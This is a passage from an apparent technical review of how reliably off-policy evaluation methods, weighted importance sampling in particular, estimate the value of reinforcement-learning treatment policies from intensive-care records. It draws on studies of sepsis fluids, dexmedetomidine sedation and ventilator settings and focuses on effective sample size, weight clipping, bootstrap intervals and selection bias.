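Patients also stay for different lengths of time, and short stays are much easier to match. Suppose half of the 3,855 patients have 4 decisions and half have 22, with 50% agreement throughout. About 120 of the short stays would match the policy, and almost certainly none of the long ones would. The ESS from the observed weights would be 120, compared with less than one if every patient had 13 decisions, but the estimate would contain no information about the half with long stays. Gottesman and colleagues had a similar problem, as their 25 matching patients stayed for an average of 3.7 steps. When they tried the deterministic policy closest to practice, which always gives the treatment that clinicians choose most often in each state, the matching patients averaged 6 steps. Patients who leave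 intensive care within a day, alive or dead, are not typical sepsis patients.

One remedy is to compare patients only with others whose stays were equally long. *State Relevance for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) describes an estimator from 2018 that groups trajectories by length, applies WIS within each group and averages the results. WIS is biased in small samples, so small groups are a problem. The average also needs to reflect how long patients would stay under the new policy, which is difficult to estimate from the records.

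### The same stays in steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours

Cutting a stay into shorter steps increases the number of decisions, which should lower the ESS. But clinicians rarely change a drip every hour, so the chance that a policy agrees with them at each step may rise. Which effect is larger depends on the data, and Sun and Tang ran a controlled comparison. They took 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, 5.9% of which ended in death, and kept only stays that could be divided into steps of every size. Each record covered up to 80 hours around the onset of sepsis, giving at most 80, 40, 20 or 10 decisions depending on the step size. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step and used the same procedure for each size, compressing the patient's history into a state, estimating the clinicians' action probabilities from similar patients, then learning policies and evaluating them.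 Survival earned 100 and death 0, so the estimated value is a survival percentage, which was 94.09 for the clinicians.

For each step size, they trained policies with eight thresholds for excluding rarely used treatments and five random starts per threshold. They then evaluated every policy on records of all four step sizes, translating its treatments where the sizes differed. In about 2,760 validation stays, the highest ESS was about 80 (roughly 3% of the sample) with 1-hour records and more than 350 (roughly 13%) with 8-hour records.

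That is a much smaller fall than the simple formula predicts if agreement per decision stays constant. Eight times as many decisions would raise the surviving share to the eighth power, turning 13% into less than one stay in ten million. Agreement per decision must therefore have been much higher in the hourly records, which makes sense if most hours continue the previous hour's treatment. The coarser records also hide some disagreement, because two patients treated differently from hour to hour can fall into the same 8-hour category.

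Sun and Tang also made two adjustments that affect these figures. They gave each recommended treatment 90% of the probability and spread the remaining 10% in proportion to how often clinicians chose each treatment, which they describe as a way to keep the ESS from becoming too small. Each disagreement then multiplies a trajectory's weight by 0.1 instead of 0. They also capped the weight of a trajectory with *H* decisions at 1.438ᴴ. A trajectory that follows the policy throughout reaches this cap if clinicians typically choose the recommended treatments less than about 67% of the time.

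Truncation makes the weights more equal, so it raises the ESS without adding any patients. If 100 patients have a weight of 1 and one patient has a weight of 1,000, the ESS is 1.2. Capping the large weight at 38 raises it to 12. The cap also biases the estimate, because the patient whose treatment best fitted the policy now counts for less than they should. Without the cap, Sun and Tang's ESS values would probably have been lower at every step size. The cap is also much looser when steps are shorter. For an 80-hour stay, it is 38 with 8-hour steps but about 4 trillion with 1-hour steps, so one patient's record in 1-hour steps can still outweigh all the others. Pei and colleagues instead kept each individual ratio between 1/20 and 20. For their main policy, which used a value estimate to choose among doses proposed by a language model, 47% of the ratios hit a limit, and the ESS was still only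 1.9 out of 500.

### Why estimated value rises as the effective sample falls

Sun and Tang plotted each candidate's estimated survival against its ESS and kept the policies that no other policy beat on both. For every step size, the estimated survival of these policies was close to 100% where the ESS was smallest and declined as the ESS grew.

The slope could mean that better treatments lie further from current practice, but it would also appear if no policy were better than the clinicians. About 94% of these patients survive anyway, so if an estimate rests on five typical patients, there is a 74% chance that all five lived and that the estimated survival is 100%. With 50 patients the chance is 5%. Choosing the best of many candidate policies therefore favours those whose few patients happened to survive. Metelli and colleagues describe an extreme case, where an algorithm that maximises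 an importance sampling estimate puts as much probability as it can on the recorded sample with the best outcome. Length of stay may also contribute. The patients who died stayed for 61 hours on average and the survivors for 46, so those who died had more decisions at which their treatment could differ from the policy's choice, reducing their weight in the estimate.

Sun and Tang avoided the unreliable end of the frontier by picking the policy with the highest estimated value among those above a minimum ESS. They set the minimum by hand for each step size, which they acknowledge may have introduced human bias. In their main set of policies, the minimums were 40, 60, 145 and 275 for 1, 2, 4 and 8-hour records. When learned and evaluated at the same step size, the selected policies had an ESS on the test patients of 48, 81, 162 and 306, so the apparent doubling from one size to the next largely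 reflects the cutoffs. Their estimated survival fell as step size increased, from 95.8% to 95.2%, 94.9% and 94.1%, as expected from the slope of the frontier.

For this reason they compare policies only on records of the same step size, and conclude that policies learned with 1- and 2-hour steps did best overall. The evidence for that is weak. At an ESS of 40, the standard error of the survival estimate is about 3.7 percentage points, and even perfect survival would be only 5.9 points above the clinicians' 94.09%. The interval for the 1-hour policy on 1-hour records, 93.5% to 97.9%, includes the clinicians' rate. On 4-hour records, the policies learned at 1, 2 and 4 hours had nearly identical values and ESS.

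A policy that meets an ESS cutoff on one set of patients can fall below it on another. Sun and Tang used a neural network to estimate the clinicians' behaviour when learning a second set of policies. Of the 16 policies selected from this set, nine fell below their cutoff on the test patients. One of them, learned at 8 hours and evaluated on 2-hour records, had an ESS of 2.19 against a cutoff of 70, and an estimated survival of 96.9%.

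### More records of the same practice

In a large sample, the ESS is a fixed share of the number of patients, so doubling the number of patients treated in the same way doubles the ESS. This helps little when the share is tiny. In the earlier example with 20% mortality, a standard error of 1 percentage point required an ESS of 1,600. With 13 decisions, reaching that ESS takes about 6,300 patients at 90% agreement, 165,000 at 70% and 13 million at 50%. The whole of MIMIC-III, which includes patients of every kind, is large enough only for the 90% case.

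Where clinicians never gave the recommended treatment, more records of the same practice don't help evaluate it. Smit and colleagues recommend pooling the open intensive care databases but warn that the extra patients may not have been treated according to the policy of interest. Records from a hospital that practises differently can be much more useful. If one hospital gives a treatment to 1% of its 10,000 patients, it provides 100 treated patients, while a second hospital that gives it to 30% of its 1,000 patients adds 300.

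Variation in practice creates its own problems because hospitals and periods differ in more than treatment. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* draws on a stroke registry of 129,033 records, but its main analysis uses only the 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. A policy learned from the earlier patients matched only 65.4% of treatment choices for the later ones. The older records would have added patients who received treatments that later became uncommon, but doctors had chosen those treatments for reasons unrelated to how well they worked. Any general improvement in stroke care over the same years would then look like an effect of the newer treatments.

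## How small is the effective sample in real patient records, and how wrong are the estimates?

Agreement rates of 50% or 90% are convenient assumptions. Gottesman and colleagues used the records of 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III to see how many patients remain in practice.

### Fifty splits of one sepsis database

They grouped four-hourly summaries of each patient's condition into 750 states, kept the usual 25 treatments, and gave a reward only at the end of the stay. They randomly split the patients into a training set of 80% and a test set of 20%, learned a policy from the training set, and estimated its value on the test set. They repeated this with 50 different splits.

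They computed five estimates for each policy. Four used importance weights: per-decision importance sampling and a doubly robust estimator, each with and without dividing by the sum of the weights. A doubly robust estimator starts from a model's prediction of the outcome and uses the weights to correct it. The fifth estimate used only a model of the disease.

On average, 25 of the 3,855 test patients kept a non-zero weight, and their stays averaged only 3.7 steps. Each estimate therefore drew on about 90 of some 50,000 recorded treatment decisions.

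The learned policy's disagreements with clinicians explain only part of this loss. A policy that always gives the treatment clinicians choose most often in each state had an effective sample of 167 patients, or 4% of the full sample, because clinicians treat patients in the same state differently. The learned policy's effective sample was 85% smaller than that.

The estimators that do not divide by the sum of the weights gave impossible values. Gottesman and colleagues regard this as a warning about the weighted versions too, which rely on the same 25 patients.

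The model-based estimates varied little but were far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues discounted rewards by 5% per step, which gave the clinicians' policy, under which 21% of patients died, a value of about 30. A value of 50 would require every patient to survive. The model estimated values of up to about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be roughly half as long as those recorded.

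They then compared the learned policy with the clinicians' policy, with one that picks treatments at random and with one that never treats. The weighted doubly robust estimator seemed to favour the learned policy: the middle half of that policy's 50 estimates lay above the clinicians' average, unlike those of the random and never-treat policies. But this estimator uses the optimistic model. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, which uses no model, the ranges widened, the advantage disappeared and never treating anyone looked best. The medians of all four policies were close together, so neither estimator could confidently distinguish a carefully learned policy from random treatment.

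### Sedation in Seoul and Salzburg

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, studied dexmedetomidine, a sedative that may help prevent delirium, an acute and fluctuating state of confusion common in intensive care. No clear guideline exists for the dose. They learned a policy from 2,531 admissions to a hospital in Seoul, choosing among 15 dose ranges every six hours, and tested it again on 274 admissions in Salzburg. The reward was +1 for a stay without delirium and −1 for delirium.

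The ESS was 3.33 in Seoul and 8.00 in Salzburg. Seoul was the larger hospital but had the smaller ESS because its patients had about 17 decisions each, compared with about 7 in Salzburg. If each decision kept the same share of the sample, that share would be 68% in Seoul and 62% in Salzburg, so the effective sample shrank at similar rates per decision.

With so few effective patients, WIS gave opposite answers in the two hospitals:

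| | Learned policy (95% interval) | Clinicians (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul | −0.475 (−3.197 to 1.222) | 0.283 (0.249 to 0.313) |
| Salzburg | 0.923 (0.005 to 2.667) | −0.251 (−0.355 to −0.139) |

No patient's total reward can exceed +1, yet more than half of the Salzburg interval lies above +1. An ordinary weighted average of patients' total rewards cannot exceed the highest recorded total, so the software probably normalised the weights differently, for example separately at each step.

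Lee and colleagues also used fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which estimates a policy's value by repeated regression, without importance weights. FQE estimated a higher value for the learned policy than for clinicians in both hospitals, at 0.390 against −0.051 in Seoul and 0.186 against −0.436 in Salzburg. The clinicians' value in Seoul can be checked directly against patient outcomes. There, 1,721 admissions passed without delirium and 810 did not, which gives an average reward of 0.36 before discounting if each admission scored +1 without delirium and −1 with it. Discounting would bring that close to the 0.283 from WIS, but not to −0.051. FQE therefore seems to have undervalued the clinicians by about 0.3, compared with an estimated advantage of 0.44 for the learned policy.

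The learned policy also recommended about half the clinicians' average dose. Clinicians gave more of the drug to patients who went on to develop delirium, probably because some of them were already harder to settle. If so, patients whose treatment matched the policy were at lower risk from the start, as with the never-treat policy for sepsis.

Lee and colleagues rightly concluded that effective samples of three and eight patients are too small to judge the policy with reasonable certainty, and that further evaluation should come before prospective studies. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with another passage, which lists as a strength that the policy's WIS interval in Salzburg lay entirely above the clinicians'. They hope that larger datasets will help, but at Seoul's ratio of ESS to admissions, an ESS of 100 would take about 76,000 admissions, 30 times as many as they had.

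### Two patients on ventilators

*Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, by Volkers, Smit and Krijthe, examines the weight each patient carries in the evaluation, using 7,281 ventilated patients from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III. Every eight hours, for up to a week, the policy chose one of five levels of driving pressure, which is related to the force that inflates the lungs. The policy's preferred level matched the clinicians' in only 17% of states.

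One of their policies had a high estimated value on the 1,457 test patients. Two of those patients held 46% and 25% of the total weight, and only 24 had a weight above the average. The two largest weights alone put the ESS between 3.0 and 3.6.

### Published figures

In the table below, "count" means the number of patients with a non-zero weight, and "formula" means Kish's formula.

| Study | Treatment | Decisions per patient | Patients evaluated | ESS | Definition |
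|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottesman and colleagues, learned policy | Fluid and vasopressors | 13 on average | 3,855 | 25 | Count |
| Gottesman and colleagues, commonest treatment | Fluid and vasopressors | 13 on average | 3,855 | 167 | Count |
| Lee and colleagues, Seoul | Dexmedetomidine | About 17 | 2,531 | 3.33 | Formula |
| Lee and colleagues, Salzburg | Dexmedetomidine | About 7 | 274 | 8.00 | Formula |
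| Volkers and colleagues, one policy | Ventilator pressure | About 11 | 1,457 | 3.0 to 3.6 | Formula, from the two largest weights |
| Sun and Tang, 1-hour steps | Fluid and vasopressors | Up to 80 | About 2,760 | 48 | Formula, capped weights |
| Sun and Tang, 4-hour steps | Fluid and vasopressors | Up to 20 | About 2,760 | 162 | Formula, capped weights |
| Sun and Tang, 8-hour steps | Fluid and vasopressors | Up to 10 | About 2,760 | 306 | Formula, capped weights |
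| Pei and colleagues, main policy | Fluid and vasopressors | About 10 | 500 | 1.9 | Formula, capped ratios |
| *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* | Clot-preventing drugs after stroke | 2 | 44,894 | 93.6 | Formula |

The formula would give lower values for the two figures from Gottesman and colleagues. Sun and Tang raised their figures by capping the weights, giving some probability to clinicians' usual treatments and selecting policies that met a minimum ESS. The other learned policies have an ESS below 100, and most have an ESS below 10. A larger database did not guarantee a larger ESS. The 274 admissions in Salzburg gave a larger ESS than the 2,531 in Seoul.

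The table covers only studies that reported an ESS. Volkers and colleagues point out that neither the AI Clinician paper nor a similar paper on ventilators reported one, although both called for clinical trials. Readers of those two papers therefore can't tell how many patients the main estimates depended on.

### Estimates that swing from one sample to the next

When a few patients hold most of the weight, swapping one of them for another can change the estimate greatly. Volkers and colleagues learned and evaluated 40 policies on 40 random splits of the same ventilator patients. The standard deviation of the estimates was 53 on a scale from −100 to +100, equivalent to about 27 percentage points of mortality. An ESS of 3 with 20% mortality implies a standard error of 46, so most of this spread could be sampling error. Some of it must reflect real differences between the policies, but Volkers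 and colleagues also consider the low ESS the most likely main cause.

The Seoul data show the same instability. Lee and colleagues divided the admissions into five groups and evaluated a policy on each group after learning it from the other four. Across the five groups, the WIS estimates ranged from 0.270 to 0.292 for the clinicians and from −0.902 to 1.086 for the learned policies. The second range covers nearly everything from certain delirium to no chance of it.

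Adding an outcome model does not always stabilise the estimate. Pei and colleagues used a weighted doubly robust estimator on 500 sepsis patients, with possible values from −1 to +1. A policy of random doses scored −1.498, which is worse than if every patient had died. A policy that follows the AI Clinician's general approach scored −0.517 with the doubly robust estimator, which implies that most patients would die, and +0.646 with FQE, which implies that most would live.

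### An average over the patients who remain

WIS mostly averages the outcomes of patients whose importance weights stay well above zero, which is why the never-treat policy looked best. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from critically ill patients, so under a never-treat policy the weights of those who died despite treatment tend towards zero, and most of the negative rewards disappear from the estimate.

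Correct weights should compensate for this, because the few critical patients who did go untreated would each count for many. But a sample may contain none of them. Suppose 1,000 patients each face a single treatment decision. 800 are mildly ill, and clinicians leave half of them untreated. The other 200 are severely ill, and each has a 1 in 200 chance of being left untreated. Without treatment, 5% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe cases die, so 22% of all patients would die under a policy of never treating.

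An evaluation of this policy gives each untreated mild patient a weight of 2 and each untreated severe patient a weight of 200. There is a 37% chance that the sample contains no untreated severe patient, in which case the estimated mortality is about 5%. If it contains one, the estimate is 24% if that patient dies and 4% if that patient survives. Whether the policy appears to prevent most deaths or cause many therefore depends on one patient.

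Sepsis care involves many decisions, which makes the problem worse. Even if clinicians withheld treatment from severely ill patients half the time, independently at each of 13 steps, only about 1 in 8,000 of those patients would go untreated throughout and so remain in the sample.

Nanayakkara and colleagues responded by moving their off-policy estimates to the supplementary material. In the main text, they argued for their sepsis policy from medical knowledge and a model of the heart and blood vessels, and did not claim that it would produce better outcomes than clinicians do.

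### Intervals that look too narrow

Researchers usually put an interval around an estimate by *bootstrapping*. They draw patients at random from the test set, allowing the same patient to appear more than once, and recompute the estimate. After several hundred repetitions, they take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. This assumes that the test set resembles the population closely enough for resampling to imitate collecting new data.

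That assumption fails when the sample lacks the patients who would matter most. In the example of 1,000 patients, if the sample has no untreated severe patients, the resamples have none either. Each resample's estimate is an average over about 400 mild cases, and the interval for mortality runs from about 3% to 7%, far below the true 22%.

Intervals can also be too narrow when one or two patients carry most of the weight. One policy in the study by Sun and Tang had an ESS of 2.19, yet the interval for its survival rate ran only from 91.6% to 99.9%. Another policy, with an ESS of 48, had an interval about half as wide. If width shrank with the square root of the ESS, as it does for ordinary averages, the first interval would have been nearly five times as wide as the second. The first interval was probably narrow because the few heavily weighted patients survived, so the resampled estimates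 were also high.

Volkers and colleagues showed how fragile such an interval can be. The bootstrap results for their highly rated ventilator policy looked reassuring, but when they removed the two patients who held 71% of the weight, the spread of the estimates grew and the lower bound fell. They acknowledge that removing patients because of their influence introduces its own bias, so the second interval is no more trustworthy than the first. The comparison shows only how much the first interval depended on two people. A random resample omits any given patient about 37% of the time but omits both of these only about 14% of the time, so most resamples include at least one of them, which keeps the estimate high.

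The interval from Pei and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their main sepsis policy had a doubly robust value of 0.881, with an interval from 0.762 to 0.968 and an ESS of 1.9. The clinicians' value was 0.667. After allowing for discounting, 0.881 corresponds to a mortality of about 2%, whereas 15% of the test patients died. They resampled patients without refitting the models, and they note that the intervals therefore leave out the variation from refitting.

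The omitted error can be large. In Seoul, Lee and colleagues used FQE to estimate the clinicians' value separately in the five groups of admissions. The estimates ranged from −0.570 to 0.436, each with an interval of roughly ±0.05. The five intervals barely overlap, although the corresponding WIS estimates were nearly identical. The intervals came from resampling patients, so they included the uncertainty from the choice of patients but not the much larger error in the regression.

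*Model-based Bootstrap for Offline Policy Evaluation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a bootstrap that may help with small samples. Resampling whole trajectories can give highly variable results when there are few of them, so the method instead estimates how often each action in each state leads to each next state, then generates new trajectories from those estimates. A generated trajectory can join the beginning of one patient's stay to the end of another's. In most of the paper's simulations, the intervals were tighter and the variance estimates more accurate than those of existing methods. However, the proofs apply as the number of trajectories grows without limit, and the method has no data to generate from when nobody in a given state received the treatment.

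### Choosing the best of many estimates

Researchers usually try many settings, random starting points and data splits, and then report the policy with the highest estimated value. This favours policies whose value was overestimated by chance, and the bias can be large.

Suppose that 40 policies are all exactly as good as the clinicians, with a true mortality of 20%, and that each estimate comes from its own 25 equally weighted patients. A typical policy would show five deaths. Any one policy has only a 2.7% chance of showing at most one death, but there is a 67% chance that at least one of the 40 will. On average, the best-looking policy would show 1.2 deaths, an apparent mortality of about 5%. With 500 candidates, there is an 85% chance that at least one would show no deaths. If the ESS were 1,600 instead of 25, the best-looking of the 40 would show a mortality of about 18%.

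Real candidates share many of the same patients, so their errors are not independent and the bias is smaller than in this example.

Volkers and colleagues reproduced this effect using a chart copied from the AI Clinician paper. The chart plots the highest value found so far against the number of models built, so its line can never fall. After about 20 ventilator models, the line appeared to show an improvement over clinicians, even though 19 of the 40 models showed none. They advise against relying on this chart without examining the uncertainty of each estimate.

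There are partial remedies. The AI Clinician's developers ranked their 500 candidates by a lower bound instead of the estimate. This penalises uncertain policies, provided that the bound is not too narrow for the reasons above. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) chose their settings by combining results from ten splits of the 2015–2018 records, so that one lucky split could not determine the choice. They then evaluated the final policy on patients admitted in 2019.

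Evaluating the winner on new patients removes the bias from selecting it. In the example above, the winning policy's mortality on 25 new patients would again average 20%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. Sun and Tang saw this kind of reversal even when they required a minimum ESS. On the validation patients, the best policies for every step size had a higher estimated survival than the clinicians' 94.09%. On the test patients, 6 of the 16 policies selected from their main set fell below 94.09%.

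## When does the effective sample size itself mislead?

A policy that meets a minimum ESS can still perform worse than expected on new patients, and chance is only one reason. The ESS depends only on the importance weights, so errors in the weights carry over to it, and it does not measure how the patients fared.

### The clinicians' probabilities are estimates

Each weight is divided by the product of the clinicians' probabilities, so small errors in them compound. If a model puts the probability of every recorded treatment 10% too low, a patient with 13 decisions gets almost four times the correct weight. An error that affected all patients equally would cancel in WIS, but a model's errors are larger for some patients than for others.

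Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, measured how errors in the estimated behaviour policy affect WIS estimates. They began with a simulated problem in which an agent moves around a map for 15 steps, with a reward near one corner and a penalty near another. They had set the behaviour policy themselves, so they could compare WIS estimates using the true and estimated probabilities. An average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could shift the estimated value by more than 50%.

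Weights need a well *calibrated* model: among decisions to which it gives a probability of 5%, clinicians should have chosen that treatment 5% of the time. A model can be good at guessing the most likely treatment and still fail this test. For the 25-treatment sepsis problem, Raghu and colleagues compared several models, including a neural network, a random forest and *k*-nearest neighbours, which finds the most similar recorded patients and counts what their clinicians did. They scored each by its distance from reference probabilities, where 0 means full agreement and 1 means no overlap:

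| Organ failure score | Neural network | Random forest | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.129 |
| 5–9 | 0.246 | 0.254 | 0.152 |
| 10–13 | 0.399 | 0.309 | 0.210 |
| 14–23 | 0.426 | 0.337 | 0.199 |

All the models did worse on the sicker patients, of whom there are fewer, and the neural network did worst on them. The comparison somewhat favours nearest neighbours, because the reference probabilities also came from nearest neighbours, found among held-out patients.

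In a second test, which used real outcomes, Raghu and colleagues split the patients into two groups, took the clinicians' behaviour in the first group as the policy to evaluate, and estimated its value from the records of the second. They compared the estimate with the average outcome in the first group. With a random split, the mean squared error of WIS was 2.48 with nearest neighbours and 4.04 with the neural network. When one group consisted only of patients who had never received vasopressors, the errors were 2.04 and 4.65. Switching between nearest neighbours and the neural network made almost no difference to a doubly robust estimator, whose error came mostly from its outcome model.

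A better behaviour model does not always give a higher ESS. Suppose 1,000 patients each face one decision, and half are mildly ill and half severely ill. Clinicians give a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones. Of the treated patients, 40% of the severe cases and 5% of the mild ones die, so a policy of treating everyone has a mortality of 22.5%. The correct weights are about 1.1 for each of the 450 treated severe patients and 10 for each of the 50 treated mild ones. These weights give the right mortality, with an ESS of 180.

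A model that ignores severity would estimate a 50% chance of treatment for everyone. All 500 treated patients would have a weight of 2, and the ESS would rise to 500. But 90% of those patients were severely ill, so the estimated mortality would be 36.5%.

Overfitting can have the same effect. A model flexible enough to memorise the records would give each patient's actual treatment a probability near 1, so the 500 treated patients would again have equal weights and the estimate would again be 36.5%. On patients outside its training data, the same overconfident model would give some recorded treatments tiny probabilities, and the ESS would fall sharply. Two behaviour models can therefore give very different ESS values for the same policy and patients, and a higher ESS is no reason to prefer a model. If researchers evaluate the estimated behaviour model as a policy, every weight is 1 and the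 ESS equals the full sample size, however badly the model describes clinicians' behaviour.

The true probabilities do not always give the most accurate estimate either. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that estimating the behaviour policy from the same data as the value often gave a lower error than using the true policy or estimating it from separate data. If clinicians choose a drug half the time but happened to give it to six of ten patients, dividing by 0.6 rather than 0.5 corrects for the chance difference. The benefit presumably disappears when the model of the behaviour policy overfits to individual patients.

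Researchers can at least check how much their conclusions depend on the behaviour model. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) does this for 14,971 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. It reports each policy's ESS next to a bootstrap interval, then repeats the comparison with two other models of the clinicians' behaviour. Correcting the weights after fitting them may also help. In *Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a correction cut the average error in estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on one standard set of benchmarks and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task. Neither test involves patients, and the method weights states and actions instead of whole trajectories.

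### Softening a policy and capping a weight

Researchers often adjust the policy or the weights to stop the ESS from collapsing, but either adjustment changes the quantity being estimated. Suppose a patient's care involves four decisions, and the probabilities that clinicians choose the treatment recommended by a deterministic policy are 0.5, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. If the patient received the recommended treatment at the first three decisions but not the fourth, the weight is 2 × 2 × 10 × 0 = 0.

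Suppose researchers *soften* the policy so that it follows the recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise acts as clinicians do. The ratios become 1.9, 1.9, 9.1 and 0.1, and the patient's weight becomes about 3.3. That weight is correct for the softened policy, but the softened policy would give about 22% of such patients at least one treatment that the original would not. A softened policy may be closer to actual use if clinicians can override the system, do so about as often as the formula assumes, and then choose what they would have chosen without it.

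*Clipping* sets an upper limit on the weight. If the fourth treatment had also matched, the patient's weight would have been 2 × 2 × 10 × 2 = 80, because only one in 80 such patients gets all four recommended treatments. With a limit of 20, the patient would represent 20 people instead of 80.

The resulting bias can be large. For example, a dataset might include 800 patients like this one and another 800 whose clinicians follow the whole recommended sequence a quarter of the time. On average, 10 patients in the first group match the policy, each with a weight of 80, and 200 in the second group match it, each with a weight of 4. If 50% of the first group and 10% of the second would die under the policy, its true mortality is 30%. The estimate from unclipped weights is also 30% on average, with an ESS of 38. Clipping the weights at 20 raises the ESS to 139 but lowers the estimated mortality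 to 18%.

A moderate bias may still be worth accepting to remove an enormous variance. Researchers can see how much bias they are accepting by recomputing the estimate at several limits. In this example, limits of 10, 20, 40 and 80 give mortalities of about 14%, 18%, 23% and 30%, so the result depends largely on the limit.

Limiting individual ratios to between 1/20 and 20, as Pei and colleagues did, can also produce weights that don't correspond to any policy. For a deterministic policy, a mismatch with the clinician's treatment would multiply the weight by 0.05 instead of 0. If clinicians give the recommended treatment half the time, the ratios are 2 and 0.05, which average 1.025 instead of the 1 expected for a real policy. The share of ratios that reach a limit is therefore worth reporting. Pei and colleagues found that their main policy, which chose only among doses that a language model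 had proposed, needed less clipping than a policy that picked the highest estimated value from all 25 treatments.

### The same weights with different outcomes

ESS is calculated from the weights alone, so it doesn't reflect how often patients die. An ESS of 100 gives a standard error of 4 percentage points if 20% of patients die and 1.4 points if 2% die. The second estimate is more precise in absolute terms, but a treatment can lower a 2% mortality rate by at most 2 points, so the evaluation is less able to detect a benefit.

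This dependence on the outcome is the first of two objections that Dutta and colleagues raise to treating the ESS as a general measure of reliability. The second is that other estimators do not average outcomes by weight. FQE uses no importance weights, so an ESS reported beside an FQE estimate, as in the study of sedation in Seoul and Salzburg, does not measure that estimate's error. Dutta and colleagues propose comparing estimators by their confidence intervals, which are in the same units for every method.

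A 95% interval is useful only if it contains the true value about 95% of the time. Researchers can test this *coverage* in a simulator, where they know the policy's true value. They repeat the whole evaluation many times on new simulated data and count how many of the intervals contain that value.

Existing confidence intervals do not always reach their stated coverage. In *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020), 200 repetitions on each of two test problems showed that intervals based on large-sample theory could be too narrow with fewer than about 200 trajectories. Coverage approached 95% as the data grew. In *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, Kostrikov and Nachum (2020) proved that bootstrap intervals are correct when there is enough data and it adequately represents the policy's actions, but acknowledged that these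 conditions often fail in practice. They resampled individual transitions. Wang and colleagues report that later work found this can misjudge the error, because the steps of a trajectory depend on each other. They also note that guaranteed intervals built on importance sampling tend to be much wider than necessary.

Learned policies add another difficulty because nearly all of these methods assume that the policy was fixed in advance, as the survey *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. Intervals are especially hard to construct for the value of the best policy when researchers must estimate that policy from the data and several policies are equally good. Neighbouring drug doses with nearly the same effect could easily produce this situation.

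Coverage in a simulator is also weak evidence about sepsis if the simulator models septic patients poorly. The split-record test that Raghu and colleagues used is a partial substitute, because the outcomes of one group of real patients provide a known answer. Researchers could repeat the test over many splits and count how often the interval contains that answer. But the test works only for policies that some clinicians followed, and those are the easiest to evaluate. On the same 0-to-1 scale as before, the two policies in the test were on average about 0.09 apart for random splits and 0.29 apart for the vasopressor split.

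The case for intervals is strong where someone has tested their coverage under conditions like those of the study. Few medical evaluations meet that standard, so the ESS remains a useful warning. Researchers can compute it before they look at outcomes, so they can discard policies with too few relevant records before seeing which ones appear to save lives. Lucky outcomes do not affect the ESS, so a low value can be a sign that an interval is misleadingly narrow, as it was for Sun and Tang's policy with an ESS of 2.19. A very low ESS is a good reason to reject a WIS estimate, but a high one is only a weak reason to accept it.

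### The 10% rule

Researchers who use the ESS as a warning disagree about how low is too low, but the most common threshold is 10% of the sample. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* describes its own ESS, 0.21% of the sample, as 48 times below this threshold, which it credits to a 2007 paper by the statisticians Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer. That paper compares ways of estimating an average when some people's outcomes are missing. Each person has a single weight and there is no sequence of treatments, so the paper offers at best weak support for applying the threshold to policies with a dozen or more decisions.

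Other studies choose their own limits. Sun and Tang set minimums by hand, between 40 and 275, which ranged from about 1.4% to 10% of their validation patients. Pei and colleagues used 10%, but applied it at every time step rather than to whole trajectories.

A minimum ESS set as a percentage of the sample also doesn't ensure precision, which depends on the absolute ESS. At 20% mortality, an ESS of 10% gives a standard error of 0.6 percentage points for the 44,894 stroke patients (an ESS of about 4,500), but 7.6 points for the 274 admissions in Salzburg (an ESS of 27). The percentage does measure how far a policy is from practice, but the estimate for a policy close to practice can still be imprecise when the dataset is small.

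A better approach is to choose the smallest benefit that would matter and require a standard error of half that size. At a mortality of 20%, detecting a fall of 10 percentage points requires an ESS of about 64, a fall of 5 points requires 256, and a fall of 2 points requires 1,600. Sun and Tang's largest test ESS was 306, in patients with a mortality of about 6%, which is enough to detect a fall to roughly 3%, or half as many deaths. These figures are optimistic because they leave out errors in the estimated probabilities of clinicians' actions and any link between weights and outcomes.

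### Confounding and badly timed records

A high ESS can mislead when the records omit something important, even if the behaviour model is well calibrated. In the example of 1,000 patients, the crude model ignored severity and gave everyone a 50% chance of treatment. If nobody had recorded severity, no model could do better. The crude model would be perfectly calibrated to the records and the ESS would be 500, but the estimated mortality would still be 36.5% instead of 22.5%.

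The goal of care, which is missing from intensive care records, is a confounder of this kind. Ren and Liao cite research in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment varied from 0% to 84%. A patient whose vasopressors were stopped for comfort care counts towards the ESS in the same way as one who recovered. The ESS also doesn't depend on the reward, so confounding in the stroke study's reward would not have changed it.

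Epidemiologists check for some of these problems by looking at *covariate balance*. After correct weighting, patients who received different treatments should be alike in age, blood pressure and everything else that preceded treatment. The crude weights in the example fail this check if severity was recorded, because 90% of treated patients and 10% of untreated ones are severe cases.

In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire checked covariate balance in the standard sepsis problem. They found no earlier reinforcement learning study of sepsis or of taking patients off ventilators that had reported this check. They compared patients who received one sequence of treatments with patients who received another. The ratio of variances between the groups diverged by the fourth step, or by the fifth when they considered only the five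 fluid levels. With 25 possible treatments at each step, four steps allow about 390,000 sequences, so few patients share any one of them.

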